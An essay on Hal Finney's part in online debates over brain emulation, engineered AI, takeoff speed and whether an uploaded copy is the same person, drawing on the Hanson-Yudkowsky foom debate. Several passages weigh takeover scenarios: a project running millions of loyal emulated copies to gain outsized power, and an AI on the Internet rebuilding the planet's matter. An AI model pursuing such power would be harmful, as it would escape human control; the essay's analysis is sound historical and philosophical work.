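# Hal Finney on brain emulation, engineered AI and the singularity

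## Hal Finney and the debate over emulated brains

Hal Finney (1956–2014) was an American programmer and cryptographer who argued online, from the early 1990s on, about the future of minds and machines. He is better known for other work. He began volunteering in 1991 on Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let ordinary people encrypt their e-mail, and in early 2009 he received ten coins in the first Bitcoin transaction, according to his obituary in The New York Times. In its early years he joined the Extropians mailing list, a meeting place for people who hoped technology would lift the limits on human life and intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson wrote on his home page that he especially enjoyed Finney's posts there. Finney also wrote on the everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. He made 33 posts on the blog Overcoming Bias between 2006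 and 2008, according to a count Hanson gave there in 2014, and was posting on its offshoot LessWrong by the time of *Dying Outside* (2009). Finney had a personal stake in whether a rebuilt or copied brain would be the same person, because he chose cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later technology can revive them. In 1992 he visited Alcor, which offers cryonics, and wrote that anyone born that day had "a better than 50-50 chance of living effectively forever". Alcor preserved his body in 2014.

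### Two routes to a machine mind

The debates Finney joined depend on a distinction between two ways to make a thinking machine. A *brain emulation*, or *upload*, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. *Engineered AI*, which the debaters often called *de novo* AI, is a machine mind that people build by design or training, without copying a particular brain. An emulation of a tax lawyer would start with her knowledge of tax law and her love for her children, while an engineered AI would have whatever abilities and aims its makers managed to give it.

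Hanson later wrote in a grant proposal that engineered human-level AI might come from either a fairly steady accumulation of software tools or a dramatic breakthrough in the design of minds. The difference matters for the debate below because a steady accumulation leaves time for many firms to take part, but a breakthrough may not.

*Singularity* generally means a period of very fast change brought on by machine minds, but writers disagree about how fast and how local the change would be. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, meant a point past which people cannot foresee events, because minds cleverer than theirs would be driving them. The statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of machines designs a better one. Hanson meant a jump to a much higher rate of economic growth, similar to the industrial revolution.

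### Hanson's argument from porting software

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) made the case for emulation that the later debates kept returning to. It appeared in *Extropy*, the magazine of the Extropian movement, and Hanson thanked Finney, among others, for comments on drafts.

The argument is based on an idea from programming. Suppose a company depends on an old payroll program, the machine that runs it is failing, and nobody left understands how the program works. The company could write a new program, but it would have to learn all the payroll rules. Or it could *port* the old one. An engineer who knows the old machine's language can translate each instruction into its equivalent on the new machine, and the pay slips will come out right even if the engineer never learns how the program handles overtime. Hanson proposed treating the brain as the old program. Engineering an AI is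 like writing a new program, which requires understanding how intelligence works, while emulating a brain is like porting the old one, which requires understanding only the brain's smallest working parts.

For this to succeed, scientists would first need good models of those parts, which Hanson took to be synapses, brain cells or small clusters of cells, each with a limited set of internal states and limited ways of affecting its neighbours. A good enough model would predict how each unit's state changes as signals reach it. Hanson was confident that such models exist, because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and because brain states remain stable under small disturbances. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that non-local effects of quantum gravity might matter in the brain, but Hanson thought this extremely unlikely. His point about stability is fair, since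 a brain whose behaviour depended on the exact state of every synapse could not work reliably. But it only supports the claim that an adequate model exists, and Hanson granted that finding one might be hard. He also expected some brain models to come close but go mad because they leave out something like the hormonal regulation of emotion.

The next step is to scan a real brain, which means taking it apart and recording every unit, its internal state and its connections to the others. Hanson assumed that this might well destroy the original, and thought some people would accept that. In a footnote he suggested that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, if the law made it easier to get permission to dissect their brains. In another he advised such patients to consider giving permission in advance. Finney, who intended to become a cryonics patient himself, had read an early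 version of the article.

The port also needs a computer large enough to run it. For his calculations, Hanson assumed that 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory were enough to run a brain at its normal speed. Nobody had measured how much a brain actually needs. An error would affect whether emulation or engineered AI came first, as well as when emulation arrived. If the true requirement were a thousand times higher, and computing power doubled every two years, emulation would arrive about twenty years later, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. Engineers trying to write an AI that needs less hardware than a brain would have those extra twenty years to finish first.

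The case for emulation coming first depends on how hard it is to design intelligence. Hanson supposed that this might be among the hardest tasks people ever attempt, so that brain-sized computers would arrive well before anybody knew how to program them to think. He called this his impression after nine years of AI research and noted that many AI researchers disagreed, so the "if" in his title reflects real uncertainty. The porting argument gives good reason to think that emulation is possible without a theory of intelligence, but weaker reason to think that it will come first, because that requires comparing two tasks that nobody had completed. The two tasks are also connected. A commenter in a 2008 discussion on Overcoming Bias observed that work towards emulation could also lead to AI that borrows from the brain's design. Researchers with half-finished brain models might learn enough from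 them to build an engineered mind before they could make a faithful copy of anybody.

Econlib (2008), an economics site, carried a different objection. Its blogger, who had tried the argument on Hanson in person without persuading him, imagined replacing a brain with an emulator and asking the emulator to catch a baseball. The blogger asked how it could do so if it had never lived in that body while the body was learning to catch. Hanson's scheme seems to have an answer. Practice changes the brain's units and connections, which the scan records, so the copy should inherit the skill. The objection is stronger against a brain model assembled from general anatomy, and it keeps some force against a scanned brain in an unfamiliar body, whose arms would have the wrong length and timing. Hanson had allowed for that problem by expecting early uploads to start in trades where crude fingers and eyes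 would do, such as writing novels or doing mathematics.

Once such uploads could earn a living, investors would have reason to pay for more of them, and Hanson expected cheap copying to push wages down. He called the start of this investment a "dawn", a sharp transition whose consequences one could predict without knowing what came before it.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky, late 2008

Fourteen years later Hanson defended a version of this forecast against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expected engineered AI to arrive first and to behave very differently. They debated on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about bias in human judgement that began in November 2006. According to its *About* page, the blog had a few dozen authors, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected the exchange as a book. "Foom" was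 the debaters' word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson based his scenario, which he set out on 22 November 2008 in a post called "Emulations Go Foom", on the incentives of investors. Nobody would fund an attempt that cost a trillion dollars and had a one-in-a-hundred chance of success, even if society as a whole would gain from the gamble. Once the cost fell below a billion, dozens of groups would try, and most would fail. Eventually one would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative. Investors would then put in far more money, and Hanson found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead of its rivals. The first emulations would be too expensive to hire out, so the leader would spend its time cutting costs. Dealing with regulators, winning over wary customers and reorganising workplaces might then take months or years. The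 world economy would end up growing much faster than before, and emulations and their owners would dominate it, but no single project would have taken it over.

Hanson drew his evidence from history. He counted three great jumps in growth, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He thought humans left other animals far behind because chimpanzees could not copy human innovations, while farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. He used Douglas Engelbart's work to test the idea that a small team might race ahead by improving its own tools. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his group was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands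 of small insights from a large community, as well as the few big ones.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's case lacked the ingredient that mattered, which he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work. Engelbart's tools helped his staff but left their brains unchanged, whereas an AI that redesigns its own thinking improves the thing doing the redesigning. A later LessWrong summary, *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, condenses his post of 1 December 2008 to the claim that such a process should either flatline or go foom, and is very unlikely to advance at anything like a human pace. Progress dies away if each improvement makes the next one harder to find than the machine's new skill can make up for, and accelerates if the new skill more than makes up for it. Steady, human-looking growth needs the two to stay nearly in balance,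 and Yudkowsky saw no reason why they should. This is the *fast takeoff* view, that an AI able to improve itself would pass from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time. He also expected the takeoff to be local, happening inside one machine or project while the rest of the world carried on as before.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) doubted that an AI would understand itself well enough to improve itself. The commenter argued that people nearly understand how a single neuron works but are far from understanding the whole network, and that an AI might have the same trouble with its own workings, as its complexity grew faster than its ability to follow. The commenter allowed that such an AI could still build a better successor, so the objection doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. But it does show how heavily Yudkowsky's argument depends on a rate of return that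 nobody had measured.

The two men also disagreed about what should count as evidence. Hanson wanted Yudkowsky to connect his abstractions to the historical record or produce other data. Yudkowsky answered that a series of growth rates was "pure phenomenology, not itself a causal model", so no one could use it to predict what happens when the cause changes. Both complaints seem right, because three past transitions are a small sample for forecasting a fourth, and describing a mechanism without measurements doesn't establish how fast it would work.

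Yudkowsky replied that the emulation scenario was "just more of the same but faster", not a singularity in either Vinge's sense or Good's. Hanson had supposed that engineers could make emulations several orders of magnitude cheaper while keeping them sane. Yudkowsky thought that anyone able to do that must understand the software well enough to upgrade it, and that the emulations would then start improving themselves after all. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably carry far more detail than it needed, so much of the saving would come from removing the excess.

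Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, used Hanson's own scenario to argue against him. The leading project could scan a few loyal experts and run millions of copies of them at high speed, giving it a workforce larger and more united than any government's. Hanson thought this paranoid. He said that firms looking for profit would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that copies would fall out with each other, as twins and ideologues do. This comparison does not answer Shulman's proposal to return the copies to an earlier saved state when they start to quarrel, which cannot be done with twins.

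Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, looking back on the debate, describes Hanson as expecting a gradual change like the agricultural or industrial revolution. This description captures the breadth of the change he forecast better than its speed, since he thought the new economy might move on to still faster growth within a few years. He also told his critics that his scenario assumed emulation without other forms of machine intelligence, so the thread could not easily settle whether emulation or another form would come first. Finney remarked in the same thread that both men's views looked like outliers among their peers.

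### Who wrote which comment

The evidence that Finney made that remark is indirect. Hanson and Yudkowsky's book reprints comments only from the debate's authors, so it leaves out Finney's. Yudkowsky moved his own old posts to LessWrong, and copies there still show who wrote each comment. For instance, Phil_Goetz6 repeatedly told Yudkowsky that outcomes other than foom were possible. But "Emulations Go Foom" was Hanson's post and stayed on Overcoming Bias. When Hanson moved the blog to Substack, a reader asked about the comments from the foom debate. Copies of the current site show the old comments without names, but they also omit names from recent comments, so the copying may be part of the reason.

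The evidence that Finney wrote the remark about outliers is the reply to it. The thread runs from newest to oldest, and the comment directly above the remark begins "Hal,". The remark's writer had ended by wondering how "Robin" felt about being an outlier, and the person replying says that almost no one else has detailed opinions on the social implications of emulation. Among those commenters, that could only be Hanson. Another Hal could have written the remark, though Finney was a regular on the blog. An archived copy of the page from before the move, with names intact, would settle the matter.

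There is weaker evidence in a different thread on Overcoming Bias, where someone answering "@Hal" says he is working on the most important problem he can find. The tone and subject suggest that the writer is Yudkowsky, but that is an inference, as is the identification of "Hal" as Finney. The reply doesn't quote Finney, so his own words have to come from another source.

Finney's e-mails are a much safer source, because a mailing-list archive normally keeps the sender's name and the date. On 7 November 2008, two weeks before the emulation thread, Finney (2008) told a cryptography list that Bitcoin seemed "a very promising idea", and the archived message still has his name and address at the top. His 1990s exchanges on the Extropians list were also by e-mail.

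## Which comes first, and how suddenly: the exchanges of 1999 and 2008

Finney had doubted a sudden singularity long before the emulation thread. In late August 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that a fairly large share of its members were naive technophiles who thought they could "take controlled sips from a tidal wave". Finney replied that many of them did not accept "the runaway AI/singularity scenario". His reply is quoted here from Yudkowsky's answer of 31 August, which includes only two short passages of it, so Finney may have given more reasons than the one that follows.

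He credited that reason to Hanson. Nobody knew how quickly raising intelligence gets harder as a mind gets smarter. Finney asked whether a mind with an IQ of 400 could reach 800 more easily than a mind with an IQ of 200 could reach 400, and said there was no evidence either way. IQ scores only rank people against each other, so a score of 400 means little, but the same question can be asked without using IQ.

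How quickly a machine improves depends on how much more work each doubling of its ability requires than the last. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the first doubling takes a year and that a machine twice as able works twice as fast. If each doubling requires the same amount of work, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and the whole endless series finishes within two years. If each requires twice as much work as the last, every doubling takes a year. If each requires four times as much work, the second takes two years, the third four and the fourth eight, and the process more or less stalls.

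Hanson had argued in 1998 that improvements do get harder, because people make the easy ones first. Chip designers, for example, had worked with better and better computer tools for decades, yet chips did not improve any faster, because the design problems got harder too. Yudkowsky objected that such cases involve minds of roughly constant intelligence and no positive feedback. He was right about the minds, but the chip case does involve feedback. Finney had told him in 1996 that engineers already needed fast computers to build faster ones.

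In his answer to Finney, Yudkowsky said that even in uncharted territory there can be grounds for believing some statements over others. He saw no reason why a computer with a million times a human's raw power could not be as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. He also saw nothing that would stop an AI running across the Internet from working out how to rebuild the planet's matter and upload its population. He thought it was moot whether progress got harder after that.

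Finney had asked how fast the difficulty grows, but Yudkowsky answered with how intelligent a machine could become. That would be a good reply to somebody who claimed that machine intelligence must stop near the human level, which Finney had not. A machine could become just as intelligent through forty years of slow work in many laboratories, and nobody would call that a runaway. Yudkowsky also took for granted software that can turn raw computing power into intelligence, which nobody knew how to write.

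As the argument continued that week, Yudkowsky estimated that the first AIs beyond human ability would arrive in 2020, and another poster thought AI might arrive much sooner than uploads. Yudkowsky also complained that conventional AI researchers stuck to systems a small team could build in a year, while he had faced up to the complexity of a whole mind. Finney answered on 2 September with a joke about a man whose wife makes the little decisions, such as where they spend the holidays, while he makes the big ones, such as what the President ought to do about the economy. Finney thought conventional researchers were working on problems where progress was possible. An untested design gets riskier as it grows, because one fundamental mistake can bring down everything built on it.

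### Finney's other remarks on timing

Finney's earliest dated comment on the question came on 30 November 1996, after Yudkowsky proposed an introductory pamphlet titled "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". Finney found the big picture plausible but called AI and uploading both "very uncertain in the time frame of three decades". He wrote that people had been predicting AI breakthroughs since the 1950s and there had been almost no progress. Uploading, he said, would need breakthroughs in very many areas, and the experiments might put conscious beings through painful or horrifying experiences, which could hold the research back further.

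In the same message he pointed out that the speed of a singularity depends partly on who is watching. If everybody starts thinking and living ten times as fast, there may be ten times as much progress per calendar year. But they would notice no speed-up, because they would also have ten times as long to get used to each change.

He was more open to a large acceleration in September 1998, during a discussion of Vinge's ideas that Hanson later put on his website. Finney reasoned that the world's total computing power would overtake its total brainpower within a few decades. If computers also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, he thought it plausible that the world's ability to solve problems would grow thousands of times over, then millions. Hanson replied that computing power growing at its present rate would double the economy perhaps every two years, and he wasn't sure this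 was as fast as Vinge meant. Finney also worried about "social shear", with some people racing ahead on new ideas while others hung back. Hanson thought economic growth had always worked this way.

Finney also did not accept that a singularity would make everything after it unpredictable. He wrote that a butterfly doesn't understand people, but its instinct to avoid large animals works well enough for dealing with them. In the same way, people might predict some simple things about far cleverer minds.

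Finney came closest to Hanson's porting argument in an e-mail exchange with a poster named Billy Brown. Finney suggested that making an upload might need only a very fine MRI scan, or a frozen brain cut into slices, with software to undo the freezing damage, while re-engineering a brain would take a wholly different level of understanding. Brown answered that a brute-force simulation of the brain's matter would need about 10^22 times more computing power than duplicating the processing the brain performs. If computers doubled in power every two years, that would be a gap of about 150 years, so Brown expected people to understand the brain long before they could copy it blindly. His figure depends on simulating molecules, which Hanson thought unnecessary. Finney was comparing copying a brain with altering one, so his argument is little help in judging whether either would come before an AI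 written from scratch.

By June 2002 Finney's doubts about AI had, if anything, grown. Yudkowsky and another poster were arguing about the dangers of AI, and Finney told them that they both assumed it would arrive early, when there was little evidence that the field was on a successful path. He mentioned the publicity around Cyc, a long-running AI project that he called a massive failure. He said that nanotechnology, biotechnology and brain enhancement might bring severe challenges long before AI did. He added that, as far as he knew, mainstream AI researchers had not endorsed Yudkowsky's plan.

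Finney doesn't say in any of these messages whether emulation or engineered AI would come first, and he seems never to have committed himself to an order. The brain enhancement he mentioned in 2002 would improve living brains rather than emulate them, so it doesn't show that he expected emulation first.

### The comments of November 2008

Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom* prompted a long argument about whether his emulation scenario deserved attention. The main sceptic was a commenter whom the others call Tim, probably the Tim Tyler whom Carl Shulman mentions in the same discussion. Tim did not want to spend time on what would happen if emulated brains came first. He said they hadn't "exactly rocked the IT world so far", and the whole idea seemed like a joke to him.

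Another commenter offered Tim seven reasons to take part anyway. One was that if emulation has a good chance of arriving by some date, people can't expect life to go on as usual much past that date. Another was that working out whether emulations would take off suddenly might also suggest what to look for in hand-coded AI. Three were about the value of the conversation, such as how informed criticism encourages academics. The reason most relevant to Finney was about disagreement. Hanson, Anders Sandberg and their colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had put a lot of careful work into these scenarios and took them seriously, so Tim ought to ask whether they knew something he didn't.

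In the next comment, which appears to be Finney's, the writer suspected that many people shared Tim's scepticism and called Hanson's view of the scenario an outlier "among futurists and computer scientists". Yudkowsky's expectation of a fast takeoff was arguably an outlier too, in the AI community, though he had himself expressed doubts that it was.

In his reply, Hanson separated the likelihood of emulation from its social effects. He thought he was nearly alone in having detailed opinions about the social effects. Most of the brain researchers he had happened to meet shared his view on likelihood, and thought emulation feasible within a century.

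Tim then said that emulated brains would probably have negligible economic value, since engineered minds would get the jobs. He thought the project so difficult and unrewarding that he sometimes wondered whether many humans would be around by the time it became possible. He also went through the seven reasons and took the point about informed disagreement more seriously than the rest, but he suspected wishful thinking and suggested that Hanson had formed his views long ago and got stuck. Somebody, probably Hanson, pointed out that Tim had written seven comments, about half of them to explain why the subject wasn't worth discussing.

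Hanson had set other kinds of machine intelligence aside in his post. Tim's forecast disputed that premise rather than anything within the scenario, and if he was right, the scenario's details hardly matter.

In a companion post published the same day as Hanson's, Shulman put Finney's question of 1999 into symbols. Let *s* be the researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving emulation, *h* the project's stock of hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Once the emulations do the research, knowledge grows at the rate

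d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*).

If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, knowledge doubles at regular intervals. If *e* rises faster, the doublings come closer together, and if it rises more slowly, they spread out. Shulman argued that steady doubling would need a very particular curve, and that a leader who obtained ten times the hardware could set off an explosion. In the equation, ten times the hardware makes every stage arrive ten times sooner, which is alarming if it turns a decade into a year. But whether the doublings speed up or slow down depends on *e*, and Shulman had no measurements of it. Finney had complained about the same lack of measurements nine years earlier.

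### Deferring to the average

Finney thought that being an outlier counted against a view. He had explained why in a 2007 Overcoming Bias post, *Philosophical Majoritarianism*. He wrote that on most issues the average opinion of humanity is a better and less biased guide to the truth than his own judgement. He therefore proposed to start from the average and depart from it only for very strong reasons. It would not be enough that his own opinion seemed sound to him, because overconfident people feel that way too.

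His argument for this uses a bell curve of opinions, with the truth somewhere to one side of the peak. The people who do better than the average are those between the peak and a point equally far on the other side of the truth. They are all on one side of the peak, so they always make up less than half. If the average is wrong by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely opinions spread), about 34% of people beat it. If it is wrong by a tenth of one, only about 8% do.

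Commenters objected that real opinions often don't form a bell curve, and this does weaken the argument. If nine people correctly guess that a jar holds 10 coins and a tenth guesses 110, the average is 20, and the nine would do worse by adopting it. A weaker claim still holds: however opinions are distributed, the squared error of the average is never larger than the average of everybody's squared errors. In the coin example, these are 100 and 1,000. So the rule works for a person picked at random, but it may not work for somebody with good reason to think he isn't typical. One commenter asked why anybody who speaks Russian should take a worldwide vote on the meaning of a Russian word.

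The sharpest complaint seems to have come from Yudkowsky, judging by a reply addressed to "Eliezer". Most people reject majoritarianism, but Finney kept to it because he thought a bias towards overconfidence was unlikely to lead him to a doctrine that told him to distrust himself. The commenter found this much weaker than the case for ignoring the majority about God, evolution or the value of cryonics. The mention of cryonics must have stung, since Finney had chosen it for himself. He could answer that his rule allowed exceptions for strong reasons, but then the rule no longer settles any case where a clever person believes his reasons are strong, as Hanson and Yudkowsky both did.

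Hanson was friendlier to the idea. In *Challenges of Majoritarianism* he called the post a great service and listed questions that still needed answers. Some are technical, such as how to average probabilities. If one person gives a fast takeoff a 50% chance and another gives it 1%, the ordinary average is about 25%. The geometric average, which is the square root of their product, is about 9% after the averaged chances of yes and no are rescaled to add up to one. Other questions matter more for the emulation dispute. Hanson asked what to do when the average differs from the view of the obvious relevant experts, whether to count people who don't understand the question, and whether to prefer a forecast of future opinion when opinion is drifting.

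Several commenters raised another difficulty. If everybody defers to the average, the average stops carrying information, since ten people who agree may be one person who looked at the evidence and nine who copied him. In *Naming beliefs*, Finney (2008) took up Rolf Nelson's remark that there was no good term for the belief a person would have held without being swayed by everyone else's disagreement. Finney thought such a belief was arguably more helpful to know, for majoritarians as well as for others. Averaging these beliefs would help with the difficulty because it would count each person's evidence once.

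The outlier comment is frustrating by that standard, because it describes where Hanson and Yudkowsky stood relative to their peers but not what its writer would have concluded from the scanning technology or the economics alone.

### Whose opinion counts

The comment compared Yudkowsky's view with that of the AI community, and Hanson's with that of futurists and computer scientists. The AI community at least worked on what Yudkowsky was forecasting, though few of its members had studied self-improving machines. Computer scientists can judge how much hardware a simulation needs, but brain researchers are better placed to judge whether a scan can capture what matters in a neuron, and Hanson said the brain researchers agreed with him. Hanson's evidence was weak, since it came only from people he had happened to meet.

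Even a proper survey of brain researchers would not settle whether emulation or engineered AI would come first. The researchers could all be right that emulation is feasible within a century, and engineered AI could still arrive in thirty years. Judging the order requires comparing progress in both fields, and few people knew both well.

Almost nobody had a detailed opinion on the social effects, so there was no average of informed opinion for Hanson to be far from. He did think social scientists deserved deference. Elsewhere in the thread he complained that people trust their intuitions about society over social scientists' work, and asked whether any social scientist found Shulman's fears of conquest remotely plausible. James Miller, an economist, answered "Yes." One economist's answer doesn't settle the question, but the exchange shows how quickly an appeal to experts turns into an argument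 about which experts to trust.

So the outlier argument gave both men a reason to lower their confidence, and gave Yudkowsky a stronger one than Hanson, because the crowd he disagreed with was closer to the subject. It didn't help choose between their scenarios, since both could be outliers and both could be wrong.

### The two routes in late 2026

Tim's forecast about jobs has held up better than most of what people wrote in that thread. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents do real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, while no human emulation yet existed to test.

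Brain emulation has progressed slowly even for tiny animals. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have abundant data on them. Yet *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, a post from November 2023, reported that nobody could reproduce all of the worm's behaviour from a model of its cells, though its author admitted to not knowing the details well. The post is three years older than Anthropic's figure, and emulation may have advanced since.

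The post is more useful for explaining why it is so hard to copy a brain without understanding it. After decades of work with a full wiring diagram, researchers still could not fully explain how a stomach circuit of about thirty neurons in lobsters and their relatives produces its rhythms. When an animal tastes something new, some of the neurons that help it learn to avoid foods that made it sick undergo chemical changes lasting three to eight hours. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron responds only to the last few seconds of input could not make sense of the data. An engineer porting a payroll program can look up what every instruction does, but a brain modeller finds out that something is missing when the simulation misbehaves, and may not know what it is.

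Hanson answers, in a passage the post quotes from *The Age of Em*, that evolution built brains to process signals reliably, so the parts that carry signals should be fairly well isolated from the rest of the cell. Artificial ears and eyes already work on that basis. He expected scientists to understand brain cells well enough "within a millennium at the most". This is a respectable argument that emulation will come eventually, but a deadline of a thousand years doesn't show that it will come first. If emulation does turn out to need an understanding of the brain, brain-like AI should follow soon after. The post's author guessed that uploads would exist without such AI for a couple of years at most.

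All this counts against the premise of Hanson's 2008 scenario, but it doesn't test his claims about what emulations would do to an economy if they came first. Yudkowsky was right about the order, but the Remote Labor Index gives his fast, local takeoff little support so far. A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is very quick by the standards of Hanson's economic history. But the index measures finished work, and a steep rise could come from larger investments as easily as from machines redesigning themselves. The leader also had a competitor, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% in Anthropic's own table.

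Finney's three decades ended on 30 November 2026. He had called AI and uploading equally "very uncertain". AI has since entered the labour market, but nobody has uploaded a whole worm, at least on the 2023 evidence. His scepticism about AI in 1996 and 2002 was fair given the state of the field at the time, but it was a poor guide to later progress. Yudkowsky's date of 2020 was too early.

The AI that did arrive also doesn't fit neatly into the old division between emulation and engineered AI. A network trained on human writing is engineered AI by the debaters' definition, because nobody scanned a particular brain to make it, and it has no one person's memories. But training, like copying a brain, doesn't require understanding intelligence first, and Hanson expected emulation to win mainly because it avoided that requirement. Engineers choose a network and a procedure for adjusting it, and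 the network gains its abilities from the data without anyone having a theory of how those abilities work.

A commenter on the 2023 post went further and argued that such training already copies people in part. When a network learns from pictures that people have described, the descriptions carry traces of the human visual system, and the network recovers some of that structure. This seems right, but text and captions record very little of what a brain does, and they blend millions of brains together. The same commenter proposed an experiment that would blur the line between emulation and engineered AI more thoroughly. Cameras and sensors would record a real mouse, and a network would be trained to control a simulated mouse until it behaved like the original. If that worked, the result would be a model of one particular animal, like an emulation, but its makers could train it without working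 out what each neuron does.

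## Would a copy be you: the duplicate arguments of 1996 to 1998

Even if brain emulation works, somebody offered an upload still has to decide whether she would survive it, because the scan may destroy her brain and the emulation may be somebody else with her memories. Finney leaned towards the *pattern view* of identity, on which a person survives wherever the right mental pattern continues, whatever it runs on. He argued for it on the Extropians list mainly by describing a series of cases, each slightly different from the last, and asking his opponent in which of them somebody was killed.

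### Moving a program

In November 1996 a list member, Chris Hind, predicted that most people would upload gradually, because designers were already thinking about implants and other enhancements. Finney asked whether someone who had become a program this way would insist on moving to a roomier computer one line of code at a time, when she could shut down on the old one and start up where she left off on the new one. When he thought of himself as a program, he was inclined to believe he would survive the move. He concluded that he would also survive being copied from "meat" to machine.

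The argument assumes that a program survives being moved, and that leaving a brain is the same kind of event as leaving a computer. Somebody who thinks survival requires a living brain will reject the comparison and say the woman died when her last neurons went. Somebody else might accept the comparison and insist on being moved line by line, however odd that looks. Finney's question is a problem only for people who want to leave the brain gradually but don't care how they move afterwards.

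A year later he argued with Harvey Newstrom, an engineer and author who became his main opponent on the subject. They discussed an original and a copy linked so that both had the same thoughts. Newstrom suspected that killing the original would make the two diverge. Finney answered that being dead is not an experience, so one of them stops while the other carries on. He insisted that the link must hold until the original has no conscious thoughts that the copy doesn't share. If it breaks earlier, the original has become different from the copy, and killing the original destroys something.

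Newstrom objected that this seemed to judge the procedure by whether other people noticed a change, while the original got nothing. Finney replied that he was judging it from the point of view of the person who walks away, and that nothing has been lost if that person remembers everything that happened to all the versions. But Newstrom was asking about the one who doesn't walk away, whom Finney's test leaves out.

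### Pausing an upload

On 12 July 1998 Finney asked Newstrom to imagine that he was an upload, and put four proposals to him:

1. Somebody pauses the program for a moment and then resumes it.
2. Somebody pauses it and resumes it on another machine.
3. The computer has two of every part, side by side, and somebody removes some of the spares.
4. Two separate computers run the program in perfect step, and somebody switches one off for good.

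Finney thought a pause was clearly harmless, while Newstrom had said that switching off a computer was suicide. Newstrom would therefore have to say at what point between the two the killing began.

Newstrom said the problem began with the pause. Finney quotes him as saying that pausing would be "killing me and then unkilling me", much like cryonics. He would count himself alive if somebody resumed the program and dead if nobody ever did. He objected to stopping while the rest of the universe went on, but not to the tiny gaps between ticks of a processor. He said he didn't know about moving to another machine, because nobody can really move a program, only load a copy and kill the original. He thought the spare parts made a second copy of him, and that each copy, if asked which to stop, would answer "Kill the other one!"

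Finney pressed Newstrom on the pause. Many computers share their time among several programs, so an upload might stop for up to a millisecond at a time. Finney asked whether Newstrom would feel that he was constantly dying and being reborn, and whether he would be dead on a slow computer and alive on a fast one. He also asked how Newstrom would feel if brains turned out to rest some neurons while their neighbours took over. Finney said he was asking only whether these things would frighten Newstrom, not what "same" means.

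This treats fear as a guide to death, but it is often an unreliable one. People can die of carbon monoxide poisoning in their sleep without feeling afraid. Newstrom's answer is also less strange than Finney made it sound, because a death reversed a millisecond later gives little reason for fear.

### The double-thick computer

Finney's best example starts with an upload running on a computer whose wires and transistors are all twice as wide as they need to be. To save money, somebody shaves each one down to half its width. The logic and signals stay the same, and the program keeps running. It is hard to believe that this change has killed the upload.

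The next step adds a divider down the middle of every component, with a switch that makes it conduct or insulate. There is one thick computer while the divider conducts, and two thin ones running the same mind in step when it insulates. Both sides always carry the same signals, so no current needs to cross the divider, and flipping the switch doesn't change the electrons' paths. If cutting away the left half is harmless while the divider conducts, it is hard to see why it would kill someone when the divider insulates. Yet in that case it amounts to switching off one of two synchronised computers, which Newstrom called death. In Finney's fullest version, of 16 July, the insulation can also vary smoothly, and he asked whether one person could gradually become two.

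Three days earlier, Finney had said that he saw no difference between two instances of a person in perfect synchrony and one. Newstrom had just complained that Finney kept asking the same question in different ways, and had said that he would object to any procedure that ended the original "me".

Newstrom replied that one individual becomes two when the divider insulates, as a cell does when it divides. If somebody carried the two sets of hardware apart, the two individuals would grow into very different entities. If somebody joined them again, only one would survive, probably a blend of both.

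Newstrom also doubted that the halves would stay identical. They would have to take turns using a shared disk and have different identifiers on a network. Only one of them would print each page on a shared printer and get any fault message. He accepted that a program able to see only its own side would notice nothing during a gradual division, but he called this a "self-fulfilling prophecy" because Finney had restricted what the program could see. He said that if no electrons ever crossed the middle, somebody had already divided the circuits and must have loaded the software twice.

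The point about printers is true of real computers, but Finney could avoid it by giving each half its own simulated world, so that nothing comes in from outside, as he did for another critic in January 1999. Newstrom's claim that the circuits were already divided has a bigger problem. Current runs along a uniform wire with nothing pushing it sideways, so one could imagine any wire as two strips, or ten. By Newstrom's reasoning, an ordinary computer running one upload might already hold ten people.

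Finney's argument also has a problem, because it starts from a concession that Newstrom may never have made. Finney wrote that Newstrom had agreed, after some clarification, that halving the wires would kill nobody. Newstrom confirmed this, but explained that cutting them in half "increases the number of circuits but destroys nothing". He seems to have pictured slicing the wires lengthwise and keeping both halves, while Finney meant throwing one half away.

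The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave a better reason for saying that the divider makes two minds. In *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006), where he thanks Finney for comments, he also imagines slicing a computer's wires lengthwise, then insulating the halves from each other. Before the insulation goes in, a blockage in the upper half of a wire would divert current through the lower half. Afterwards it would not, and the two halves could compute different things if they received different inputs. Because the insulation changes what the halves would do in such cases, even if it changes nothing they actually do, Bostrom counts one stream of experience before it and two after. He also accepts that imperfect insulation can produce a fractional number of experiences, between one and two.

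Bostrom's main ethical argument is that if a second identical brain added no experience, there would be nothing wrong with copying a brain in agony. This is a strong reason to count the experiences separately, but Bostrom says he is not discussing personal identity. One person might have both experiences, and she could then survive the loss of one of the brains.

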